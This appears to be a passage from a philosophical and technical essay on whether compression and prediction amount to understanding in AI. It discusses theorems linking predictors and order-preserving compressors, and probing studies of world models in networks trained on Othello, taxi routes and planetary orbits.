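Khalifa concedes that there can be understanding without explanation but treats explanation as its ideal. He argues that for each of Lipton's examples, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would provide the same understanding and more. The orrery's user, for instance, would understand more by also knowing what keeps the planets in their orbits. This seems a fair compromise, because it makes explanation the standard for judging how much someone understands but doesn't require it for all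 understanding.

The dispute between Lipton and Strevens matters less than it might seem for predictors that can't state their reasons, because on neither view does that inability show a lack of understanding. If Lipton is right, such a system could understand through unspoken knowledge of causes. If Strevens is right, it would have to grasp a correct explanation but wouldn't have to be able to state it. Queloz and Beckmann also think that a system's failure to explain doesn't show that it lacks understanding. They regard explaining as an attempt to pass a mental model on to someone else, and a system could have a model without being able to pass it on. They suggest looking at the system's mistakes instead. A system with a model should make regular mistakes where the model's assumptions fail, while a system without one should make erratic mistakes.

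Some philosophers would still deny that a system understands a subject if it can make predictions about it but can't explain anything. Linda Zagzebski accepts that a chicken-sexer can *know* a chick's sex without being able to say how, but it sounds much stranger to say that someone understands the US Civil War and can explain nothing about it. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, considers a practical kind of understanding that doesn't depend on explanations. It consists of skills that an agent has learned, can use deliberately and is responsible for having. He denies that any current or near-future algorithm has it, though he thinks scientists can use AI to improve their own skills. His responsibility condition is demanding, and it is more about whether a system deserves credit for an ability than about what the system can do.

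Most language models have the opposite problem from the orrery's user, since they produce explanations very easily. A model's correct explanation of the tides is no better evidence of understanding than the physics student's correct arrow on the slope. People are unreliable here too. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often think they understand how a helicopter stays up or how pedalling drives a bicycle when they don't. One can test whether a person or a model is using a stated explanation by changing the facts in it. The Moon's tidal pull falls with the cube of its distance, so anyone who uses that explanation should be able to work out that a Moon twice as far away would raise tides about an eighth as high.

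## Whether compression guarantees prediction

Working out the tides under a more distant Moon is a prediction, and most arguments that compression amounts to understanding also rely on prediction. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) traces this line of argument to Mahoney's 1999 proposal, which treated predicting a text as equivalent to compressing it. When computing time is limited, that equivalence holds for only some kinds of compression.

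### Turning code lengths into probabilities

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. A compressor can also be used as a predictor by assigning probability 2⁻ᴸ to each message with an L-bit codeword, so that shorter codewords mean higher probabilities. For example, if a compressor gives the messages AA, AB, BA and BB the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The first letter is then A with probability 3/4, and if it is A, the second letter is also A with probability 2/3.

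Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, show that this works for any source of data if computing time is unlimited and the code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. The predictor's excess loss, the average number of bits it uses beyond the minimum possible for that source, is never greater than the compressor's.

Prediction is difficult because the predictor has to add up the probabilities of all the messages that could still follow. If messages are 1,000 letters long and the alphabet has two letters, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible messages.

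### Compressors that keep messages in order

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) examines whether the equivalence holds when both systems must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the message's length. The answer depends on whether the compressor is monotone, or order-preserving, which means that sorting the messages alphabetically also sorts their codewords. The code for AA, AB, BA and BB has this property, but would lose it if AB and BA exchanged codewords.

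Their theorem shows that one can turn an efficient predictor with an excess loss of δ bits into an efficient order-preserving compressor with an excess of at most δ + 2 bits. Conversely, one can turn an efficient order-preserving compressor with an excess of δ bits into an efficient predictor with an excess loss of at most δ bits. These are totals for a whole message, so the two extra bits hardly matter for a long one.

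The first half uses arithmetic coding. The messages' segments lie in alphabetical order along the line from 0 to 1, so the codewords do too. Finding a segment doesn't require listing every earlier message. Suppose a predictor always gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. The three-letter messages that come before BAB either begin with A, with total probability 0.6, or are BAA, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The segment for BAB therefore starts at 0.744. Its length is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096, which corresponds to 3.4 bits, and the codeword 11001 represents a stretch of the line inside that segment. The theorem's two-bit allowance covers rounding up to a whole number of bits and keeping the code prefix-free.

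For the second half, Mazor and colleagues decode random bits. Someone tosses a fair coin, writing 0 or 1 each time, until the tosses spell out a codeword, and then decodes it. A message with an L-bit codeword comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so a predictor that uses these probabilities needs no more bits for the message than the compressor did. (If a sequence of tosses never spells out a codeword, the procedure assigns it to a neighbouring message, which can only raise that message's probability.)

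Predicting the next letter requires knowing what fraction of all possible toss sequences decode to messages with a given beginning. In an order-preserving code, those sequences form a single block. Each end of the block can be found by decoding the sequence in the middle of the range, checking whether the resulting message comes too early or too late in alphabetical order, and repeatedly halving the range. For sequences of 1,000 tosses, this takes about 1,000 steps. If the code scrambles the order, the sequences may be scattered among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and halving the range no longer helps.

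### A key at the end of the string

Mazor and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, no method works for every compressor. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and modern encryption depends on them. Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses.

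Suppose a generator turns a random 128-bit key into 1,000 bits, and a file contains those 1,000 bits followed by the key. A compressor that reads the whole file can store only the key, because the receiver can run the generator again to recover the rest. No code can use fewer than 128 bits on average, since the key is the only random part.

A predictor that reads from left to right reaches the key last. Before that, it has to assign probabilities to 1,000 bits that look like coin tosses, so its loss on them is about 1,000 bits. Its excess loss is therefore at least about 872 bits, and about 1,000 if it can't predict the key either. The 1,000 bits determine the key in principle, but trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

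The predictor can't do much better. Its probabilities for all 1,000-bit strings add up to 1, so it can save ten bits or more on at most one in 1,024 of them. If it saved that much noticeably more often on the generator's output, one could use it to distinguish the output from coin tosses, which no efficient test can do.

In the paper's construction, the generator doubles the length of an n-bit key, and the key again comes last. An efficient compressor reaches the n-bit minimum exactly, but once n is large enough, every efficient predictor has an excess loss of nearly n bits. The proof is about what happens as n grows, so it doesn't strictly cover a 128-bit key, but the reasoning is the same.

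This compressor scrambles the order of the messages. Sorting the files alphabetically orders them by their pseudorandom bits, so the keys at the end are in no apparent order. By the theorem, an efficient compressor that preserved the order would do as badly as the predictor.

The example works only if the generator is secure. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers can learn to predict a widely used family of generators not designed for cryptography. The number of outputs they needed before exceeding 90% accuracy grew only as the square root of the generator's modulus. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the generator is secure, no efficient predictor can compress the output much, and the output contains almost no structure for such a predictor to learn.

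Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse. If there are no one-way functions, not even ones that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths, then one can turn any efficient, near-optimal compressor into an efficient predictor that is almost as good. The order of the codewords would then no longer matter, but secure encryption of the usual kind would be impossible.

One-way functions also limit compression. Zimand (2024) shows in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* that they exist if and only if some efficiently generated data are hard, on average, to compress almost optimally. The file in the example is easy to compress only because it ends with the key; without the key, no efficient compressor could reliably shorten the other 1,000 bits.

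### The order of reading

If the key came first, a predictor with the generator built in would need 128 bits for the key and almost none for the rest. With unlimited computing time, the order would not matter, as with the rain and the wet street. Finzi and colleagues prove that it can matter for efficient predictors, again assuming that a kind of one-way function exists.

Trained models show a similar effect. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model reading two prime numbers and then their product needed about 32 bits to encode the whole string, while a model reading the same strings backwards needed about 44. The product gave the second model less than one bit of information about one of the primes, because factoring is much harder than multiplying.

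Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but they estimated that the model learned more structure from them. They measure structure by L(M), the length of the model part of the best efficient two-part code. In this experiment, more learning went with a longer total description, which is a problem for judging how much a system has understood by how few bits it needs.

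### Why gzip made a poor predictor

Delétang and colleagues made gzip predict by checking how many bits each possible next byte added. They gave gzip and Chinchilla the left halves of photographs and had them fill in the right halves, row by row. Both produced incoherent pictures, but gzip's were much noisier.

They point out that good compression doesn't strongly guarantee good samples, because small errors accumulate as each guess becomes part of the input for the next. Their method also looks only one byte ahead, so it misses that a familiar string of several bytes may add very little to the compressed size, since gzip replaces repeated strings with short references.

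Mazor and colleagues describe another error, which comes from measuring lengths in whole bits. Suppose each letter is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If each possible next letter adds a whole number of bits, the ratio between the probabilities inferred from those lengths must be a power of two. The nearest choices are 1/2 and 1/2, or 2/3 and 1/3. The second is better, but it still wastes 0.014 bits per letter, or 14,000 bits over a million letters. Decoding random bits avoids this because it works with complete messages, so the rounding error occurs only once per message.

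They suggest that order explains why predictors made from compressors have generally been worse than compressors made from predictors. Order may be part of the explanation, but gzip is also a much weaker compressor than Chinchilla. Even if gzip preserved order, the theorem would guarantee only a predictor as good as gzip's code lengths.

### Which kind of compression the identity claim needs

Someone who argues from compression to prediction, and from prediction to understanding, therefore needs compression that is efficient and order-preserving. A language model with arithmetic coding meets both conditions, but the step from compression to prediction is then trivial because the compressor is already a predictor.

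The step matters more for other versions of the identity claim. Chaitin's theories are short programs, and Wilkenfeld's representations are whatever a person can usefully unpack. Neither has to keep messages in alphabetical order, and it would be odd to make understanding depend on that. In Chaitin's sense, the generator's program and key are a short theory of a million bits of its output, and the program runs quickly. Yet no efficient predictor could anticipate those bits without the key. The equivalence does return if computing time is unlimited, and Chaitin could reply that he ignores computing time. But the argument then guarantees prediction only for machines that can try all 2¹²⁸ keys, which real machines can't do.

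A defender could fairly object that nobody writes books this way, though some real files come close, such as the log of a computer simulation that lists its random numbers and then the seed that produced them. A detective story has a milder form of this structure, since its author may have chosen the culprit first and then worked out the clues. But a good reader can infer the culprit from the clues, whereas nobody can infer the key from the generator's output. The theorem doesn't establish how much ordinary text resembles such output. According to Goldberg and colleagues, results of this kind don't yet provide guarantees for particular language models.

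Ordinary compression guarantees one useful kind of prediction, as Goldberg and colleagues explain. If a message consists of a long question followed by one of a few possible answers, one can compress the question with each answer and compare the lengths. On average, the excess loss on the answer is no greater than the compressor's excess on the whole message, even if the code doesn't preserve order. So if a novel ended with the culprit's name, one could use a near-optimal compressor of whole novels to predict the name.

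The guarantee is weak unless the compressor is extremely good. The culprit's name accounted for only three of the detective story's 500,000 bits, so a compressor that uses four bits more than the minimum on the whole novel might still predict the culprit no better than chance. The same is true of order-preserving compressors, because the theorem limits the total loss, not the loss on any particular word.

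The theorem also doesn't show whether either system understands anything. The method of decoding random bits only gives the compressor messages and reads the codewords, so it would work equally well with a lookup table as the compressor. A large prediction loss doesn't always come from ignorance of how the data arise. An engineer who wrote the generator's program knows exactly how it produces each bit, but can't predict the next one without the key. The compressor in the example uses the same program and does far better only because it can read the key at the end of the file.

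## Whether strong predictors learn the structure behind their data

Training a network for low prediction error might give it a model of the domain its data describes, or only a collection of regularities that happens to predict well. Its predictions alone don't show which it has learned, so researchers have looked inside trained networks and tested them on tasks left out of training. Sutskever's argument from the detective story works only if the network learns a model. On the by-product view, a network without one may understand the notation but not the world. The identity claim is harder to test, because a network that predicts well without a model is a counterexample only if it has compressed the data as well as a network with a model would.

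### Finding the board in a network's activity

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs it traps. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so the last few moves aren't enough to work out which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The lists gave only the squares played, without the rules or the board, yet the model learned to produce legal moves. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it could have produced them by exploiting superficial statistics or by keeping an internal record of the board.

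Li and colleagues looked for a record of the board using probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered the board. The researchers then altered the activity to represent a different board, and in some situations the network's moves changed to suit it. The second step matters because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

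The best probes in the original Othello-GPT study were non-linear, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, can recover the board if it looks for whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Othello-GPT moves for both players in turn, so representing discs this way lets it use one set of rules for both colours, as a defender of compression would expect.

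Later studies both strengthened and complicated the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test of "unsupervised grounding". But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer. One layer can do little move-by-move calculation, which suggests that some of the information the probe detects comes from shortcuts. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues likewise described Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics", or many narrow rules that each cover a few situations.

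In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether Othello networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network briefly on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84.

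In this test, the network gained nothing useful about boards from training on millions of Othello games. But when the task was to determine which colour had more discs, earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which helps to explain the failures. When the networks reconstructed a board, their mistakes often left the set of legal moves unchanged, so they had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

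A network trained to predict the next move can learn more than that prediction requires, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) explains why. Computation at one point in a sequence can help with predictions at later points. Because a transformer applies the same weights at every point, a feature that is useful in one place also appears in others. Nothing guarantees, however, that the network will learn a complete model of the structure behind its data.

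It is unclear whether the Othello results count against the identity claim, because they measure how often a network's top-ranked move is legal, not code length. A network whose top-ranked move is always legal may still assign poor probabilities to the other moves. Researchers could settle this easily for games of random legal moves. If a position has n legal moves, recording the next one takes log₂ n bits, and averaging this over many positions gives the minimum code length per move for any predictor. If a network came within a tiny fraction of a bit of that minimum and still couldn't use the board in a new task, that would be a serious problem for the claim that understanding Othello is the same as compressing Othello games. If networks improved at compression and at the new task together, the failures so far would show only that those networks hadn't compressed the games well enough.

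### The street map implied by taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a larger domain, the streets of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

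When given start and end points that they hadn't seen together, the networks produced possible routes 96% to 99% of the time. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes were the shortest available. Probes could also read the current intersection from each network's activity more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned the map. A network that had learned it should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. When two routes lead to different places, it should allow some continuation after one and not the other. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with the legal turn that the network gave the lowest probability, always leaving a route to the destination.

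| Training routes | Next turn legal | Treats routes to the same place alike (1 = perfect) | Finds what distinguishes two places (1 = perfect) | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes with detours at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 93% |

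The map drawn from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors couldn't account for this, because routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, produced a far more accurate map.

The detour results are weak evidence about compression, even though they look like strong evidence against the networks trained on shortest routes. A driver forced off the shortest route is on a route that never occurred in the training data, so knowing how to recover from a detour doesn't help compress that data. Even an ideal predictor of shortest routes could therefore fail this test, and a defender of the identity claim can say that it would understand shortest routes but not Manhattan.

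The random walks are a better test because they can include any legal turn. Vafa and colleagues prove a result that favours the compression view. In any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, a predictor that is exactly right about which next steps are possible is also right about every longer sequence, so it passes all their tests. The random-walk network treated equivalent routes differently half the time, so it can't have been exactly right about which next turns were possible, even though its preferred turn was almost always legal.

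A predictor can be nearly right while capturing almost none of the structure behind its data. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows this with a version of Connect Four on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into any column that isn't full until they have filled the board. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 keeps no record of the game, but all the moves it allows are legal in more than 99% of possible positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, this predictor needs about 19,650 bits to encode a whole game. A predictor that counted the discs in each column would save only about 230 bits, mostly near the end of the game.

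A gap of about 1% in code length can thus separate a predictor that tracks the whole board from one that tracks nothing. This doesn't refute the identity claim, since the one that tracks the board does compress better. But the claim is hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows the minimum code length for ordinary English. Without it, nobody can tell whether the last 1% that a model has failed to remove from its code length is noise or the structure of what the text describes.

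The kind of training data also mattered in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on championship games and one on artificial games. The two had looked similar in earlier tests, but only the network trained on artificial games recognised when two openings led to the same board and coped with unexpected moves. Part of the difference may come from the test, which checks which moves a network treats as legal. A network that predicts expert play well should give a terrible move almost no probability, so it can look as if the network hasn't learned that the move is legal.

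### Planets without gravity

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the laws Newton used to explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. In new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumed each planet stayed where it was.

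They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the correct forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The researchers also gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times.

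The researchers conclude that the network, trained on simulated orbits, had learned piecemeal rules instead of one law. The experiment is convincing evidence of what this network failed to learn, but much weaker evidence about compression, because of how the researchers made the data. They left out the pull of the planets on one another and placed each planet by solving Kepler's equation, which gives its position on an ellipse at any time. Kepler's laws therefore describe the data completely. Newton's law explains why the orbits are ellipses, but it would not compress a list of positions along them any further. A repeat with pairs of bodies of similar mass gave equally poor results, but those orbits are ellipses too.

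Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer can learn either description, depending on how much of the past it sees. They first identified a flaw in the earlier design by Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated words. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors.

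They then trained networks that could see either the last 100 positions or only the last two. Linear probes scored as follows, where 1 means that the probe reads the quantity perfectly:

| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation shows why two positions lead to force. If r(t) is a planet's position at time t and Δt is the time between observations, then

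r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the planet's acceleration, or the force on it divided by its mass. The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions can improve on the straight line only by working out the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

The network with the longer context, which had Kepler's description, predicted better than the one with something like Newton's, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues take this to show that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding. They describe the Keplerian network as in effect memorising its training data, and expect only the Newtonian one to handle situations unlike any in training.

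That description understates what the Keplerian network did, since it inferred the shape of each new orbit from the first points. Liu and colleagues also only speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations. Their result does count against the claim that whichever network best predicts a set of data must have found the deepest account of it, but a defender of compression doesn't need that claim. Queloz and Beckmann point out that Kepler's laws are a good code for planetary positions but a poor one for moons, comets, tides and falling objects, and that Newton's laws become the shorter description once the data include all of these.

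An experiment that could count against the identity claim would therefore need data that Newton's law helps to compress, such as simulated systems of several bodies that visibly pull on one another. The experimenters would know the shortest code length that the simulation's random choices allow, because they wrote the simulation. They could then give the force test to a series of increasingly accurate networks. If the networks approached the minimum code length and still applied a different law to every sample, good predictive compression would not be enough for understanding gravity. If their laws converged on Newton's as they approached that minimum, the earlier failures would look like a result of poor compression.

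The experimenters would also have to count the length of the model, L(M). A network that uses a patchwork of five formulas for five samples could still have an excellent L(D|M), but five formulas take more bits to write down than one formula for all the samples. Someone who measures understanding by the total, L(M) + L(D|M), already has a reason to rank the patchwork lower.

Larger models have had similar trouble, though the published tests are small and the models have since been replaced. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet in each of five solar systems, with the size of the force at 10 of 450 moments. They asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Within one system the force depends only on distance, so anyone who recognised the numbers as gravitational forces could have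 calculated the rest from a single value. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three, so they probably had trouble recognising where it applied, as did the physics student who learned about slopes by rote.

In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues found the same gap in logic puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for treating such sets alike.

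### The same picture from two networks

The networks in these studies all made mistakes that a better predictor would have avoided. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs look identical. Each network takes a point's coordinates and gives its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture of a skull.

One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 images at a time. A program then made small random changes to the networks behind those favourites, sometimes adding new parts. Nobody had set out to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network into layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layout and random weights, and trained it to copy the picture by gradient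 descent, the usual method.

Since the only inputs are points in a picture, one can also draw what each unit does. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early, and later units add the eyes, nose and mouth to both sides together. In the trained network, the units show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves match only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close an eye and still leave a recognisable skull, while in the trained network it smears the picture.

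Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles one regularity with several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. They suspect that large language models have the same defect. One of their examples is GPT-3, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but answered ten each time when the objects were three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they acknowledge that such errors become harder to find as models grow. They argue that the defect may remain but be hidden, since the trained network's image of a skull has no visible errors either.

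The skull challenges judging a system by its predictions more strongly than the orbits do, because better predictions can't remove the difference between the two networks. Both need the same number of bits to encode their remaining errors, practically zero. Whether the skull challenges the identity claim depends on how one measures the model.

Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes the two networks. A program could run the bred network to draw the skull, then train the second network on the drawing from a stated random seed. So however tangled the trained network's weights are, its shortest description exceeds the bred network's by at most the length of the training program and the seed. Levesque's Book A, the enormous table of sums, likewise has a short description, because a short program could print it.

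The compression view is easier to defend if compression is measured by what each network uses as it runs. The bred network has only 24 distinct patterns of activity and uses the same ones for both sides of the face, while the trained network has many more. The bred network is the better compression on this measure, so the case supports a compression view based on the mechanism. Refuting that view would require two networks that gave the same answers and were equally compact, but differed in how well they could build on what they had learned.

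Kumar and colleagues haven't yet shown that the tidier network learns better. They argue that it should, because a change to a shared part carries over everywhere the network uses it, but their evidence only shows how the picture changes when someone alters the weights. The training data included every point of the skull, so the experiment had no unseen cases on which the trained network could fail. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) suggests that a difference might show up under intervention, since two internal representations can match on everything observed but differ on the results of interventions. The skull experiment can't test this either, because changing a network's weights isn't an intervention on the thing it represents.

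### Categories that compress and categories that people use

A concept such as "bird" is a compression too, because it lets people treat thousands of species alike for many purposes. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether language models and people group things in the same way. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychological experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. For each of more than 40 models, they used a standard algorithm, k-means, to group the words by the lists of numbers that represent them in the model.

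The groups matched human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.55 on average at each model's best layer. But the models captured typicality poorly. In most of them, the similarity between an item and its category's name correlated at less than 0.2 with people's typicality ratings.

Shani and colleagues then gave each way of grouping the items a score, with lower being better:

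complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits saved in identifying an item by knowing its group. With eight items in two groups of four, identifying an item takes three bits, or two if its group is known, so the complexity is one bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β is the weight given to distortion, which Shani and colleagues set to 1. The models' groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups tested. They conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories that preserve more meaning.

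The comparison favours the models because it measures distances between their own representations, and k-means forms clusters by making those distances small. People formed their categories without reference to any model's representations, so their categories were very unlikely to score better. The result shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a language model's representation of words, which is a much weaker claim than that people compress the world less well.

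Among the models themselves, however, the better compressors tended to match human concepts more closely. Encoder models such as BERT, which learn to represent a passage by reading all of it at once, compressed better than the decoder models that predict the next word, with less distortion at any given complexity. They also tended to agree better with people. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 for matching human categories, as well as or better than models 100 times its size, and encoders generally did better on typicality.

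Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation among 13 models between the compression score and results on MMLU, a broad exam for language models (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). This doesn't conflict with the correlation Huang and colleagues found between compression and benchmark scores, because Huang's team measured the bits needed to encode text, while Shani's team measured how neatly a list of nouns falls into clusters.

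If a fairer study found that better compressors match human concepts less well, Wilkenfeld could easily accept the result, since he counts only compressions that are useful to a person. Someone who holds the identity claim without that restriction could answer that human concepts aren't the standard of understanding. For example, a zoologist who groups whales with bats rather than sharks understands whales better than most people do, even though the grouping departs from how whales look to most people.

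The defender could also say that human categories are efficient codes for more than words. People use them to predict what an animal will do, what a tool is for and how an object will feel. Shani and colleagues cite work by Zaslavsky and colleagues that fits this reply, because it treats colour names and categories of animals and artefacts as efficient codes. One could test the reply by measuring how many bits a category saves in describing facts that weren't used to form it, such as whether an animal lays eggs or whether a tool floats. If human categories saved more bits on such facts than a model's, they would be the better compression, and their poor score would reflect the choice of data. It would count against the identity claim if a model's categories saved more bits across all the facts people care about, but people who learned to use those categories still reasoned worse about the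 things in them.

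## When a strong predictor can be said to understand

People can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it understands. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm et al., 2026) illustrates this with two programs that predict how far a dropped object falls. One looks up the answer in a list of measurements. The other calculates it from the formula d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. In a test, the lookup program gets 83% of the answers right and the formula program 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who thinks understanding means performing well will say the lookup program understands falling objects better, while one who thinks it depends on what is inside the program will choose the formula program, which represents how distance varies with time.

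### Which system, which target, which sense

Chen and colleagues suggest that anyone who says a machine understands should specify the system, the target and the kind of understanding. The system might be language models in general, a single trained model, that model with a search engine, or the model together with the person prompting it. The target matters because a model may understand English grammar much better than it understands tides. The kind may be model-based, which depends on the system's internal representations and algorithms, or ability-based, which depends on what the system can do. Either kind may also require a certain history, such as contact with the thing understood, or conscious experience.

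On a model-based account, a test score is only evidence of understanding, while on an ability-based account it may be part of what understanding is. But an ability-based account needn't imply that the list of measurements is better than the formula. If the list covers only whole seconds, it doesn't include the distance for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5² ≈ 30.6 metres. Changing g to 1.6 gives the distance on the Moon. So someone who cares about performance on new cases will also prefer the formula. The two kinds of account lead to different conclusions only when the list already covers every case.

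Chen and colleagues deliberately don't choose between these accounts. People who mean different things by "understand" can use their framework to end an argument, but not to decide whether compression is understanding.

### Four systems and the tides

Suppose that the target is the tides. A zip program has compressed a textbook about them. A lookup table holds a correct answer to every question about tides that fits in 200 characters. A present-day language model answers questions about tides and much else. Finally, a neural network has learned from decades of tide-gauge readings to forecast sea levels better than any other method, but nobody can work out how it does so. The main views give these verdicts on whether each system understands the tides:

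| View | Zip program | Lookup table | Language model | Uninterpretable forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity claim | Slightly at most | No, if its stored size counts | As far as it compresses facts about tides | Yes, if it saves more bits than it takes to describe |
| Wilkenfeld's account, extended to machines that compress as people could | No | No | In places | No |
| By-product view | No, only patterns in the text | No | Depends on the structure it has captured | Yes, but opaquely |
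| Understanding as grasping an explanation | No | No | Only if it grasps the explanations it gives | Only if it grasps why the sea rises |
| Understanding as requiring grounding | No | No | Disputed | Perhaps, through the gauges |
| Performance alone | No | Yes | As far as its answers hold up | Yes, for forecasts |
| Freeborn's model | No | No | Left open | Yes, if irrelevant changes don't upset its forecasts |

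The disagreement about the zip program nearly disappears once everyone specifies what the program is supposed to understand. A defender of the identity claim can say that the program has a slight understanding of which strings recur in the textbook, and Queloz and Beckmann would hardly object.

Only someone who judges understanding by performance alone has to say that the lookup table understands. They can reply that nobody could build a table that large, as Shieber argued of Block's machine, but that doesn't explain why the table would understand if somebody did build it.

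The views disagree more about the tide forecaster. Tides are the sum of many regular cycles, and a network could learn the size and timing of each cycle at each port without representing the Moon. On the by-product view, this could still be understanding, because the cycles are real structure in the sea's behavior. Someone who requires an explanation would say that the network knows *how* the water moves but not *why*. The forecasts alone support the claim that it understands sea levels at those ports. Showing that it understands tides would require checking whether it could also handle a change in their cause, such as a more distant Moon.

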